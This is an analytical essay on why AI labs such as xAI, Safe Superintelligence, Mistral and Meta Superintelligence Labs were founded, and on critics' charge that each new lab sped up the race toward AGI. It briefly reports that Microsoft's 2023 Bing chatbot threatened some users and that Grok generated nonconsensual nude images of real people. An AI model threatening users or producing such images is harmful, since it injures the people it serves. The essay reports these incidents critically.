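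Dubach, who has no obvious stake in Anthropic's reputation, doubts that this is enough. He thinks the frameworks may have developed in parallel under similar regulatory pressure, which makes the race-to-the-top claim harder to test than it looks. ChatGPT had certainly alarmed regulators, and Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park that November. In May 2024, within days of Google DeepMind's announcement, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.

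Meta helps distinguish the two explanations. It had as much computing power as almost anyone, but it did not publish a policy when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, and it lost no obvious business or standing by waiting. After signing the Seoul commitments, it released its own framework, but only in February 2025. If rivals' example had been enough, Meta should have moved earlier. A promise to governments seems to have mattered more to a company that did not already want a reputation for caution.

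Imitation probably played some part, especially in the form the policies took. Governments needed something specific to ask for, and Anthropic had already published a working example by the time of the Bletchley summit. A lab at the frontier could therefore have influenced its rivals through governments as well as directly. This is a weaker claim than Anthropic's, because it makes the race to the top depend on governments being willing to push labs. It also fits Karnofsky's view that the world cannot reach a low level of AI risk unless government policy plays an important part.

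The policies that spread were voluntary, and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank that studies AI, told Perrigo that they "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive" and that governments should set the thresholds. Anthropic's own record partly supported his concern. In its 2023 policy, the company promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as a third-level model without having publicly defined the fourth. A spokesperson said that the 2023 version was outdated.

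Amodei had wanted Anthropic's restraint to change what its rivals did. But when Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, cited the rivals' speed as a reason. Futurism quoted him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

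## xAI and later labs: the same claim with new rivals (2023–2026)

Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, on 12 July 2023, five years after leaving OpenAI's board. He again presented a new lab as a counterweight to builders he distrusted, but this time OpenAI was one of them. Several other well-known researchers and executives started labs in these years. Some argued, like Musk, that a worse builder would otherwise win. Others had different reasons, and a few thought the fear of AGI was misplaced.

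### Musk's second counterweight

xAI's stated mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe". Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, counted 12 men on the launch website, including Musk, and noted that most had worked for Google or DeepMind. The company's adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which had published a warning about AI that spring. The chief executives of OpenAI and DeepMind had signed it.

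Musk explained his reasons in two live audio conversations on Twitter. On the evening of the launch, he spoke with Representatives Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. According to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, he told them he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way".

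In *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries*, Hawley quotes the longer version Musk gave two days later. Musk described his quarrel with Page again, then said that OpenAI had become closed and "voracious for profit". AGI was now going to happen, he said, so one could either be a spectator who had little influence on the outcome or a participant who could create a competitor that was "hopefully better" than Google DeepMind or the alliance of OpenAI and Microsoft.

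This is Altman's 2015 argument with OpenAI added to the list of worse builders. As reported, Musk did not discuss in either conversation whether another rich lab might bring AGI sooner. He had distrusted OpenAI since at least September 2020, when it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. He posted at the time that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft," according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site that covered the 2026 trial. He testified that Altman later reassured him.

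The argument about concentrated power was weaker in 2023 than eight years earlier. In *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, Hagy (2023) quotes Musk: "You don't want to have a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI." But Musk had just named two powerful rivals, and Anthropic had been selling Claude since March. If the danger is a single leader, there is a strong reason to start a second lab but much less reason to start a fourth or fifth. Musk also said that competition keeps companies honest, an argument that could justify any number of new labs.

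He therefore needed to show that xAI would build AI better than the others. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and seek the truth, because it would find a world with humans more interesting than one without them. He did not want to program a fixed morality into it, arguing that this risked creating the opposite as well, a danger AI researchers call the Waluigi problem, after a Nintendo character's evil double. He also thought it dangerous to train an AI to be politically correct or to hide what it thinks is true, noting that the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* goes wrong after its makers tell it to lie.

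There are good reasons to want an honest AI, but the argument that curiosity would make an AI safe is weak. Biologists find many animals fascinating and still keep them in cages. The Waluigi problem also seems to apply to honesty as much as to morality, since a system that learns what truthfulness is also learns what a lie is. Hagy adds that truth can be hard to pin down, and that critics therefore doubted it was a good goal to build an AI around.

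Musk told the congressmen that policymakers should spend a few years learning about AI before starting oversight. In the same conversation he predicted that a digital superintelligence, smarter than any human at anything, would exist in five or six years, so on his timetable the rules would come very late. A forum post titled *Elon Musk Announces xAI* reproduces a summary of the second conversation, in which Musk accepted "a little bit" of slowing down for safety. Altman had also planned in 2015 to start the lab first and call for regulation afterwards.

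### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, four months before xAI's launch, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. Musk was one of the best-known signatories.

He had already formed a company that might compete with OpenAI. A Nevada business filing, which came to light only in April, listed him as the director of X.AI Corporation, founded on 9 March, according to eNCA's *Elon Musk forms X.AI artificial intelligence company*. That month the Financial Times reported that he was discussing funding with investors in Tesla and SpaceX and had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors, according to Metz and McBride. Reid Hoffman, who had sat on OpenAI's board, told them he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing a pause while trying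 to speed up his own effort. Hoffman had a competing interest, having co-founded another AI company, Inflection, with DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman.

OpenAI's lawyers questioned Musk about the letter twice. In a September 2025 deposition, he said he had signed because "it seemed like a good idea" and he wanted to urge caution, as more than 1,100 experts and others had. He denied that his new company was the reason, according to The Indian Express' *Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has* (2026). At the trial, William Savitt asked why he had not disclosed the company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" with hundreds of other signatures, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

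Signing the letter and starting a company can be consistent, since someone can want every lab to stop and still prefer to take part if the others carry on. Musk said roughly this in July. But he formed X.AI before the letter came out, so he cannot have been responding to its failure.

The pause would also have required little of him. It applied only to models stronger than GPT-4, and his two-week-old company was not training one. A six-month halt by the leading labs would have helped him catch up. This does not prove that he signed for that reason, and most of the other signatories had nothing similar to gain. But readers of the letter had good reason to want to know about the company, and the letter being non-binding does not explain why he kept quiet about it.

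### A company "in the exact same space"

The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, raised a related point on 30 April 2026, before the jury came in. The lawyers were arguing about what Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness, could tell the jurors. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide mentioning the risk of a catastrophic event, and that OpenAI objected. Molo told the court that "we could all die" because of AI, according to Delouya, Gold and Maruf in *Elon Musk’s courtroom showdown with Sam Altman started this week*.

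According to Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*, the judge answered that, despite these risks, Musk was creating a company "in the exact same space". She suspected plenty of people did not want to put the future of humanity in his hands either. When Molo insisted the risk was real, she said she believed that he believed it, and called it "ironic" that his client was developing the same technology. She barred any mention of extinction in front of the jury.

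She made the remark while deciding what evidence the jurors could hear, so it was not a finding about Musk's sincerity. It also doesn't refute the founding argument, since people who accept that argument will build the thing they fear. She went further in her other comment. Musk had always assumed that he could tell which builders were too dangerous to trust, and the judge pointed out that other people might consider him one of them.

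Savitt also pressed Musk on xAI's legal form. Axios reported that Musk had told the court OpenAI could not be safe because it sought to make a profit. By that reasoning, xAI, also a for-profit company, could not be safe either. Savitt asked why Musk had never started another nonprofit if the form mattered so much. "Why would I start another nonprofit when I already started a nonprofit?" Musk replied. Ortutay reported that he also testified that OpenAI's leaders "stole it".

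The answer explains his anger better than it explains xAI. If OpenAI's leaders really had taken the nonprofit from him, the public had lost the kind of lab he thought it needed, and he was free to start another. He had also long doubted the nonprofit form. In a 2016 email quoted by Delouya and colleagues, he wrote that setting OpenAI up as a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because DeepMind was moving so fast. In February 2025 he and a group of for-profit investors tried to buy OpenAI's assets. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, told the jury in closing that a man who believed AGI had to be nonprofit and open source would have launched his own company that way. The jury didn't have to weigh her argument, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

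Musk's record on openness is also mixed. He admitted under questioning that xAI had not released the code of its most advanced models, and said it would.

By Musk's own testimony, taking part has not given him much influence over the outcome. In 2023 he said xAI was "definitely" competition for OpenAI. In 2026 he called it only "technically" a competitor, with a "very small market share", according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*. KQED reported that he had folded xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July.

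xAI's conduct does not support the claim that it is the safer builder. In his deposition Musk contrasted its chatbot, Grok, with ChatGPT, saying that nobody had committed suicide because of Grok. In January 2026 users of his social network flooded it with nude images of real people, which Grok had generated without their consent. Some of the images reportedly showed minors. The European Union and California's attorney general opened investigations, some governments banned Grok, and four people sued xAI in a proposed class action. These harms are very different from the loss of control that Musk fears, but a company that cannot prevent them gives outsiders little reason to trust it with something more powerful.

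### Safe Superintelligence and the promise not to sell

Ilya Sutskever chose a different remedy. He had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, then regretted it, and he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. On 19 June he announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. They wrote that safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and only product, and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

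They described a danger in the way AI companies work, with management distractions and product cycles pulling researchers away from safety. They did not name a rival or say that a worse builder would win if they stayed out, though anyone who knew Sutskever's history could guess that he had OpenAI in mind. Their claim was about how to build superintelligence, and it would apply even if every other lab had good intentions.

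Safe Superintelligence's founders planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Outsiders can't easily check whether safety is ahead, particularly at a lab that sells nothing, because customers and independent researchers have no model to test. By selling nothing, the company had fewer distractions but gave up the influence over rivals that Anthropic hoped to win in the market.

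At the end of 2025 the company had released no product, so it had kept its promise in the literal sense. It had raised about $3 billion, and investors had valued it at $32 billion that spring. One of them was Google's parent company, which Sutskever had helped OpenAI compete against. Sutskever argued that a lab without customers could put nearly all its computing power into research, while its larger rivals had to use much of theirs to run products. He also thought new ideas were again becoming more important than scale, which was close to what he had believed in 2016.

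Commercial pressure reached the company anyway, through its staff. In 2025 Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and when Sutskever refused, it hired the chief executive, Gross, and Sutskever took over the job. That November Sutskever said in an interview that the default plan was still to go straight to superintelligence, but that the company might release something earlier if the work took a long time. He had also come to see value in letting the public watch powerful AI arrive gradually. These are respectable reasons, and OpenAI has long given a similar one for releasing its models step by step. But investors who have put in billions will presumably want a return at some point, so the lab has only postponed the pressure to sell.

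### Founders with other reasons

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at DeepMind and Meta, founded Mistral in Paris in the spring of 2023. They told investors that a handful of American companies were coming to dominate the field and that Europe had no serious contender. As an alternative to the Americans' closed models, they offered open ones that customers could inspect and run themselves. Like Musk, they feared concentration, but the harm they had in mind was economic and political dependence. Mensch has compared talk of AGI to talk of creating God, and says he does not believe in it. He rejects the argument that a dangerous technology is coming and that careful people should build it first.

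Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She and her colleagues complained that knowledge of how to train advanced AI was concentrated in the top labs, which limited public debate and made the systems harder to use well. They promised to publish research and code and to build AI that people could adapt to their own needs, but they did not name a rival who would do it worse.

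Two of Murati's colleagues, John Schulman and Andrew Tulloch, had been on the list of salaries and offers that Brockman sent Musk in 2016. Schulman had since worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tulloch left for Meta within the year.

Meta joined the contest openly in June 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg reorganised its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and began hiring from rivals at very high pay. The following month he published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. He wrote that others in the industry, whom he did not name, wanted instead to direct superintelligence centrally, automate all valuable work and leave people living on a share of the output.

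This is a version of the founding argument, since Zuckerberg thought the next few years would decide which vision won. It is also close to the "individual empowerment" of Altman's June 2015 plan, although Musk and Altman that year considered Zuckerberg's company less responsible than themselves. Zuckerberg thought the worse outcome was that people would lose their independence. He mentioned new safety risks but did not present Meta as the more careful lab.

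Of the labs started since xAI, Reflection AI comes closest to the earlier labs' founding argument. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two former DeepMind researchers, founded it in 2024 to build coding agents. In October 2025 they raised $2 billion to develop open frontier models. Laskin called Chinese models such as DeepSeek's a wake-up call, because if Americans did nothing, someone else would set the world's standard for AI. In effect, he argued that an American company should build these models because its rivals would build them anyway. He feared reliance on Chinese technology, and he did not claim that Reflection would be more careful than the Chinese labs about the risks of AGI.

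Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, made the opposite argument. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company to develop systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He has long maintained that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and his case for a new lab is that rivals pursuing them will not build it.

| Lab | Year | Rival named | Claimed difference | Released since |
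|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2023 | Google DeepMind; OpenAI with Microsoft | An AI that seeks the truth | The Grok chatbot and its models, with the newest still closed in April 2026 |
| Mistral | 2023 | The big American AI companies | European, with open models | Open and closed models, beginning with Mistral 7B in September 2023 |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | None | No product before superintelligence | Nothing by the end of 2025 |
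| Reflection AI | 2024 | Chinese developers of open models; closed American labs | Open American models at the frontier | Asimov, an agent that helps engineers understand code (2025) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 2025 | None | Shared research and AI that users can adapt | Tinker, a service for customising open models (October 2025) |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2025 | Unnamed others in the industry | Superintelligence in the hands of individuals | New models and consumer products, including Vibes, a feed of AI-generated video (2025) |

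Only Musk made the argument in roughly its 2015 form, warning of a danger to humanity, naming a builder he distrusted and claiming he would do better. Laskin and Zuckerberg used parts of it. Mensch, Murati and Sutskever justified their companies without it.

### From Google to OpenAI to China

Founders usually named the company they knew best as their rival. Altman and Musk feared Google, which had bought the lab Musk invested in. Amodei had worked at OpenAI, and in early 2025 he called the years since he left "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). China is an exception, because these founders have less direct knowledge of how careful Chinese labs are.

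China first came up in OpenAI's correspondence as a country that might steal the lab's work. When Musk forwarded the article about China's AI plans in July 2017, he commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed, and that this was perhaps another reason to change course. The risk of theft gives a lab a reason to guard its secrets, but it does not necessarily give it a reason to move faster, since the rival may also obtain whatever the lab builds.

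In a February 2023 essay, which Hagy quotes, Altman wrote that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm to the world. Musk took the opposite line at xAI's launch, telling Khanna and Gallagher that he thought China would be open to an international framework. He said he had raised AI safety with senior Chinese officials, and that they had responded to his warning that a superintelligence could take power from the Communist Party. Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said that even if China's leaders took the warning to heart, they would not slow down enough, and that Xi Jinping would use AI to strengthen his control. Musk acknowledged that he had a vested interest in China, but he did not use China as a reason to build.

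American attitudes hardened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. Michael Froman, who hosted Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, recalled a fair degree of panic in Washington and talk of a "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

Amodei thought DeepSeek's cost was unremarkable because it fit an existing trend, in which the cost of building a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year. Spending on the best models still rises about tenfold a year, he said, because each improvement makes it worthwhile to spend more on a smarter model. It worried him that a Chinese company had matched the engineering of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for the first time. Until then, he said, only three to five companies, all American, had been able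 to make frontier models.

Amodei concluded that the United States should keep advanced chips out of China. He reasoned that more chips always produce a better model, however cheap a given level of ability becomes, and he estimated that China's main chipmaker was about four years behind Nvidia. He could imagine laws that restrained companies in America and allied democracies, but he found it hard to imagine two countries slowing down significantly when the technology had so much economic and military value. He supported talks with China and thought they might produce narrow measures against AI systems that act on their own, especially if there was strong evidence that the danger was close.

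In another interview that year he went further, saying he did not advocate stopping or pausing the technology and thought neither was possible. America's geopolitical adversaries would keep building it, he said, and investors with trillions of dollars would oppose even a slight restraint.

American law does not bind China's government, but it does bind most of the investors, and some of them own shares in Anthropic. By mentioning the investors, Amodei conceded that AI seems inevitable partly because of the money behind companies like his own.

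Amodei's support for export controls is also in tension with the idea that powerful AI is coming regardless. If America can keep China years behind by withholding chips, China's progress depends partly on American decisions, and the lead could give America time for a slower and more careful approach at home. Amodei would probably answer that the lead is temporary. He expected China to close the gap in chips within ten or twenty years, and he thought that whoever dominated AI would also dominate militarily and economically everywhere. If he is right, the leader has a strong incentive to use its advantage to go faster. The race then continues even when one side is well ahead, because neither side trusts the other to stop.

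In July 2026 the American labs disagreed over policy on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese companies dominated the category. Jensen Huang of Nvidia led an open letter urging the government not to restrict these models, and Google and OpenAI signed it. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Amodei wrote that he had never called for a ban on open models and that forbidding American companies to use Chinese ones would do little to stop hostile governments. He still wanted tighter control of chips.

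Anthropic has also accused Chinese labs of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", in which they train cheaper models on Claude's answers. Critics reply that distillation is a normal part of AI development, and that Anthropic has little standing to complain after paying $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The accusation resembles Musk's 2017 worry that China would take what American labs made. If the accusation is accurate, Chinese labs owe some of their progress to American ones, which weakens the claim that China would have built the same systems just as quickly on its own.

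## The charge that each new lab sped up the race

American labs have learned from each other, as Chinese labs have learned from them. Each new lab could hire its rivals' staff, read their papers and show the rivals' results to investors. Critics have argued since 2015 that the founders therefore caused much of the race they said they feared. These critics dispute the founding argument's assumption that another lab would not bring AGI any sooner, which Altman and Musk barely discussed.

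### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, has made the charge most harshly. About six years after OpenAI's launch, he wrote on Twitter that it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He also blamed it for ending a "nascent spirit of cooperation" in the field, a claim LessWrong readers debated in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. In February 2023 he spoke on the crypto podcast Bankless, the first of a run of interviews that TIME (2023) described. He recalled a conference on AI disaster that Musk had attended, and his hope that powerful people were at last taking notice. He said the result was OpenAI, which he called "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything".

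Yudkowsky thinks the founders worried about who would own AI when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build a superintelligence that would not kill everyone. If he is right, a lab that spreads the technology and speeds up its development does harm no matter who runs it. Scott Alexander had made a similar point when OpenAI launched. In a parable reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, well-meaning elites make sure that no country can monopolise atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building one, and within a week both hemispheres are in ruins.

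Yudkowsky thinks it hardly helps to have a better lab build AI. He told the New York Times, in a profile DT Next reprinted as *DoomsdAI*, that OpenAI's management was noticeably worse than the rest of the industry and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but that "none of this makes a difference". Someone who thinks a careful lab has a fair chance of building AGI safely will disagree, and has to weigh the extra care against the time lost to a faster race.

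In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, an early 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argued that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline" because they bring money and attention that make dangerous systems arrive sooner, leaving safety researchers fewer years to prepare. He wrote that people worried about AI in the early 2010s had mainly wanted to avoid a race, and hoped that DeepMind, the first big AI company, would go slowly and avoid hype. In his account, Musk wrecked that plan by founding OpenAI.

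The plan was weaker than Alexander implies. By 2015 Google owned DeepMind and had a second large AI group, and Facebook had a lab too. DeepMind was not avoiding hype either. One participant in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* asked whether OpenAI's 2020 announcement of GPT-3 had really escalated matters more than DeepMind's 2016 announcement of AlphaGo, its program that plays the board game Go.

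Remmelt Ellen, who works with AI Safety Camp, a training programme for researchers, makes this charge against Anthropic. He calls its founders "moderate accelerationists" who repeatedly sped up AI while presenting their work as safety. He thinks they did the most to speed it up before Anthropic existed, when Amodei and several future co-founders scaled up OpenAI's language models. Ellen says he is making one side's case, and he concedes that Anthropic has been less reckless than OpenAI with its releases, though he thinks this is a poor standard.

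The journalist Karen Hao reached similar conclusions in her history of OpenAI, on which Ellen relies heavily. She argues that no other company, in Silicon Valley or in China, would have made OpenAI's bet on scale when it did, because the bet required billionaire backers, an unusual ideology and a fund-raiser of Altman's ability. She found that Anthropic, for all its criticism of OpenAI, differed little from it except in style.

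Stuart Russell warned at the Musk trial, AP reported, that the first company to reach AGI would keep pulling further ahead. His warning helps explain why good intentions might not slow anyone down. To founders who believe it, coming second is nearly as bad as not competing. A founder who fears what a rival would do with AGI may have even more reason to hurry than one who only wants to make money.

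### Altman's answer to Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023, Altman turned the accusation back on Yudkowsky, posting that in his opinion Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced the post, in which Altman credits Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded when the subject was far outside respectable opinion, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

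Altman was probably teasing, and he was a better candidate for the title himself, since his company had released ChatGPT two months earlier. But the details are accurate. Yudkowsky did find DeepMind its first major investor, and DeepMind's sale to Google then gave Musk and Altman the rival they feared. People who warned that AGI could end the world also persuaded a few ambitious listeners that it could be built, and that whoever built it would matter enormously.

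Yudkowsky's share of the responsibility does not reduce OpenAI's, because he warned people against building AGI and Altman took the warning as a reason to build it. But Altman's point makes it harder to say what any single founding caused, since each one depended on those before it. OpenAI might not have been founded without DeepMind, and Anthropic would not have taken the form it did without OpenAI.

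### Money

A new lab can speed up the race by attracting money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The best-documented case is Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI. In *Ten years*, a look back at its first decade, OpenAI recalls that by 2017 it had several promising results, including a language model that had learned something about meaning, and knew it needed "massive computational power" to scale them up. Its donors could not pay for that.

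According to Hao, Microsoft's executives were ready to invest by early 2019, but Bill Gates held out. OpenAI's game-playing program and robotic hand did not interest him much. He wanted a model that could digest books and help with research. In April a small group of OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged version of GPT-2, their latest language model, and he was impressed enough to let the deal go ahead. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and then built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips.

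Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips at once to train a single model. At the time, researchers considered a model large if it trained on a few dozen. Some colleagues doubted the plan would work, and others thought smaller steps would be more scientific and predictable. Amodei insisted, with support from Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, and the result was GPT-3. By Ellen's figures, the team increased the computing power behind its models 10,000-fold in three years.

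This episode supports the critics, because the money followed a demonstration that OpenAI's researchers had prepared to win over a particular investor. Ellen suspects that without the demonstration OpenAI might have run out of computing power. That is plausible, though Microsoft's other executives already wanted the deal and Gates might have changed his mind later.

Anthropic's funding is a more mixed case. Its first round raised $124 million in May 2021, according to Dubach, and much of its early money came from wealthy people who cared about AI safety. Few of them would have funded an ordinary AI company, so their money probably added to the total spent on large models. In April 2023 Anthropic was seeking much more. A leaked pitch to investors described a model ten times more capable than the best then available, which would require spending $1 billion over 18 months.

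Anthropic's later investors, such as Amazon, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and large venture firms, would very likely have put money into another AI company if Anthropic had not existed. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, and Dubach puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $78 billion up to 2028. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic was probably right that others would take the investment, but his point applies much better to these later rounds than to the first.

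### People who leave to start the next lab

Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change labs, and nearly every lab since 2015 has begun with people from an older one. The 2015 pay contest showed how much OpenAI's founders thought a single researcher could matter.

When researchers leave one lab to start another, the number of researchers stays the same, but there is one more organisation that has to buy its own computers, train its own models and find its own customers. The new lab also gains methods that the old one might have kept to itself, which mattered more as labs began to publish less.

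Anthropic's founders had to hurry to enter the race their lab was meant to slow. Hao reports that Amodei and his colleagues decided that if they were going to leave OpenAI, they had to do it at once. They had learned from their own scaling laws that frontier models would keep getting more expensive, so anyone who waited would soon be unable to compete. One of those who left told her, "we're on a clock".

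Knowledge also spread through people who joined existing labs. Geoffrey Irving, a research leader on OpenAI's safety staff, moved to DeepMind, OpenAI's original rival, in October 2019. Hao writes that he soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI, which argued for language models and the benefits of scaling them up. When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to customers in June 2020, the model's success persuaded DeepMind to put more resources into the same approach.

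Publishing research also helped speed up the race. Amodei, Kaplan and colleagues published the scaling laws in January 2020, and the GPT-3 paper followed that year. Ellen asks why Anthropic's founders, who later kept such research to themselves, had not done so at OpenAI. Amodei's plan at the time was to scale up as fast as possible and delay release, so that OpenAI would have a lead it could use to work on safety. The plan depended on OpenAI keeping its research secret and Altman holding back release, but OpenAI did not keep the secrecy and Altman put GPT-3 on the market quickly. According to Ellen, Amodei apparently felt misled.

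### ChatGPT and the pressure to release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and its effect on Google is the clearest evidence that one lab can change how fast another moves. Google already had the technology to build a chatbot. Its researchers introduced the transformer, the type of neural network GPT models are based on, in 2017. They also built the conversational systems Meena in 2020 and LaMDA in 2021, but Google had not released either as a public product.

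Some people at Google wanted to go faster. Hao reports that after GPT-3 appeared, Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. The company's leaders refused, but they changed their minds and declared a "code red" when ChatGPT became popular enough to threaten the search business. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. In April it merged Google Brain with DeepMind, and the combined lab developed Gemini.

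Google's leaders had known about GPT-3 for more than two years by then, but they responded only after seeing evidence that ordinary people wanted the product. By Hao's account, Meta followed a similar course. Its researchers had asked for more resources after GPT-3 without success, and Zuckerberg committed the company fully only after ChatGPT.

Chinese companies had also treated large language models as one project among many. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in his country could have raised $1 billion for such an expensive technology without explaining exactly what it would be good for. ChatGPT showed what the technology was good for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was briefly hopeful. In *AI #2*, from early 2023, he welcomed news that China, despite "ChatGPT fever", was putting censorship and social stability ahead of AI development. The same issue reported that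 OpenAI had cut the price of ChatGPT's technology for developers by 90%.

Hurried releases can also be careless. In February 2023, Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot that used an early version of GPT-4 and threatened some users. In what he called guesswork, Alexander suggested that Microsoft had skipped safety steps that OpenAI would have taken.

Anthropic held back the first Claude to avoid starting a race, but was selling it within months of ChatGPT's launch. Its founders had no plan for staying out of the competition once someone else had started it.

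Anthropic then added to the pressure. In July 2023 it let Claude read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as much as ChatGPT could handle. In October 2024 it was the first to release an AI agent that operated a computer's browser by itself, though the early version worked poorly. In February 2025 it launched Claude Code, a tool that writes software. Although Ellen admits that none of Anthropic's early releases was a major advance on the state of the art, they gave rivals something to match.

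Google's conduct before ChatGPT fits poorly with the founding argument. In 2015 Google was the company Altman and Musk feared most, and they founded OpenAI to be more careful. Yet Google had a chatbot that it was not rushing to release, and for several years it moved more slowly than OpenAI, which released first. Google may have held back to protect its advertising income or its reputation, and Musk's worry about Page's private views could still have been sound.

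### How crowded the field became

When OpenAI started, its founders named essentially one rival. Ten years later, several companies were at the frontier and many more were behind them. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, hundreds of AI start-ups have raised $100 million or more.

Alexander used a different measure, the time it takes rivals to catch up. He wrote that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had models comparable to OpenAI's GPT models within a few months, and that small start-ups matched its image generator, DALL-E, in a similar time. He concluded that nobody had won a commanding lead and that the labs had "moved everyone forward together".

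These measures show that the field is crowded and the leaders are close together, but not that crowding made AI arrive sooner. The causation could run the other way, since fast progress attracts founders and investors. Many of the start-ups with $100 million build products on other companies' models and do not compete at the frontier. And if rivals are only months behind the leader, removing the leader might delay progress by only months, so the small gap supports the labs' defence as much as the critics' charge.

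The critics' better point is that the two leading companies both began as the safer alternative to an existing lab. Second Thoughts describes OpenAI and Anthropic as setting the pace, and calls the race between them the "most pivotal race" in the industry.

### What would have happened anyway

Much of what ChatGPT needed existed without OpenAI. Google had developed the transformer, employed some of the best researchers and ran its own data centres. Nvidia was making better chips every couple of years for customers that included video gamers and cloud companies. In 2018 Google released BERT, a language model that soon became standard in research. Amodei's team at OpenAI expected that if they did not scale up language models, another company soon would.

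Other groups were building large models, several of them following OpenAI's example, but they were not willing to spend very large sums on a single one. According to the GPT-3 paper, the model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind.

"It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," Altman said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025), adding that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. This is hard to reconcile with his near-certainty, in his email to Musk the following May, that nothing could stop AI. If serious people would hardly discuss AGI, a well-funded lab devoted to it could make a big difference to when it came. The founders were not taking much of a risk by proposing it if it was bound to come soon regardless. Altman could reply that he was predicting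 only the long run, in which fashions change, but OpenAI could still have brought AGI forward by years.

Estimates of how much OpenAI sped up AI development vary widely. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by "at least a few years". Alexander pointed to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date for superintelligence moved from 2043 to 2031 in about a year. He blamed OpenAI's push for some of that shift, but thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. Twelve years is best treated as an upper limit on OpenAI's effect, since it measures a change in opinion and other companies' work contributed to it.

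To estimate the range roughly, suppose that without OpenAI nobody would have spent more than a tenth of what GPT-3 cost, so everyone else would have had to wait for the price to fall tenfold.

- If the price of computing halves every two to three years, as it roughly did for decades, a tenfold fall takes between about seven and ten years.
- If the cost of a model of a given ability falls fourfold each year, which is Amodei's estimate and includes better methods, it takes about 20 months.

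Amodei's rate comes from a field that OpenAI's success had already filled with money and talent, and progress would probably have been slower without them. Ellen's "few years" falls between the two results. The weak point is the assumption that nobody else would have raised their budget. Jeff Dean was asking Google to raise its budget in 2020, although by then he could cite GPT-3 as a reason. OpenAI probably brought a ChatGPT-like product forward by one to five years. There is little evidence for a larger effect or for no effect.

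The effect on when AGI arrives should be smaller. A company that started later would have had cheaper chips and better tools, so it could have made the same progress faster. Delaying the first popular chatbot by three years might have delayed AGI by one year, or by almost nothing if the bottleneck was some scientific idea.

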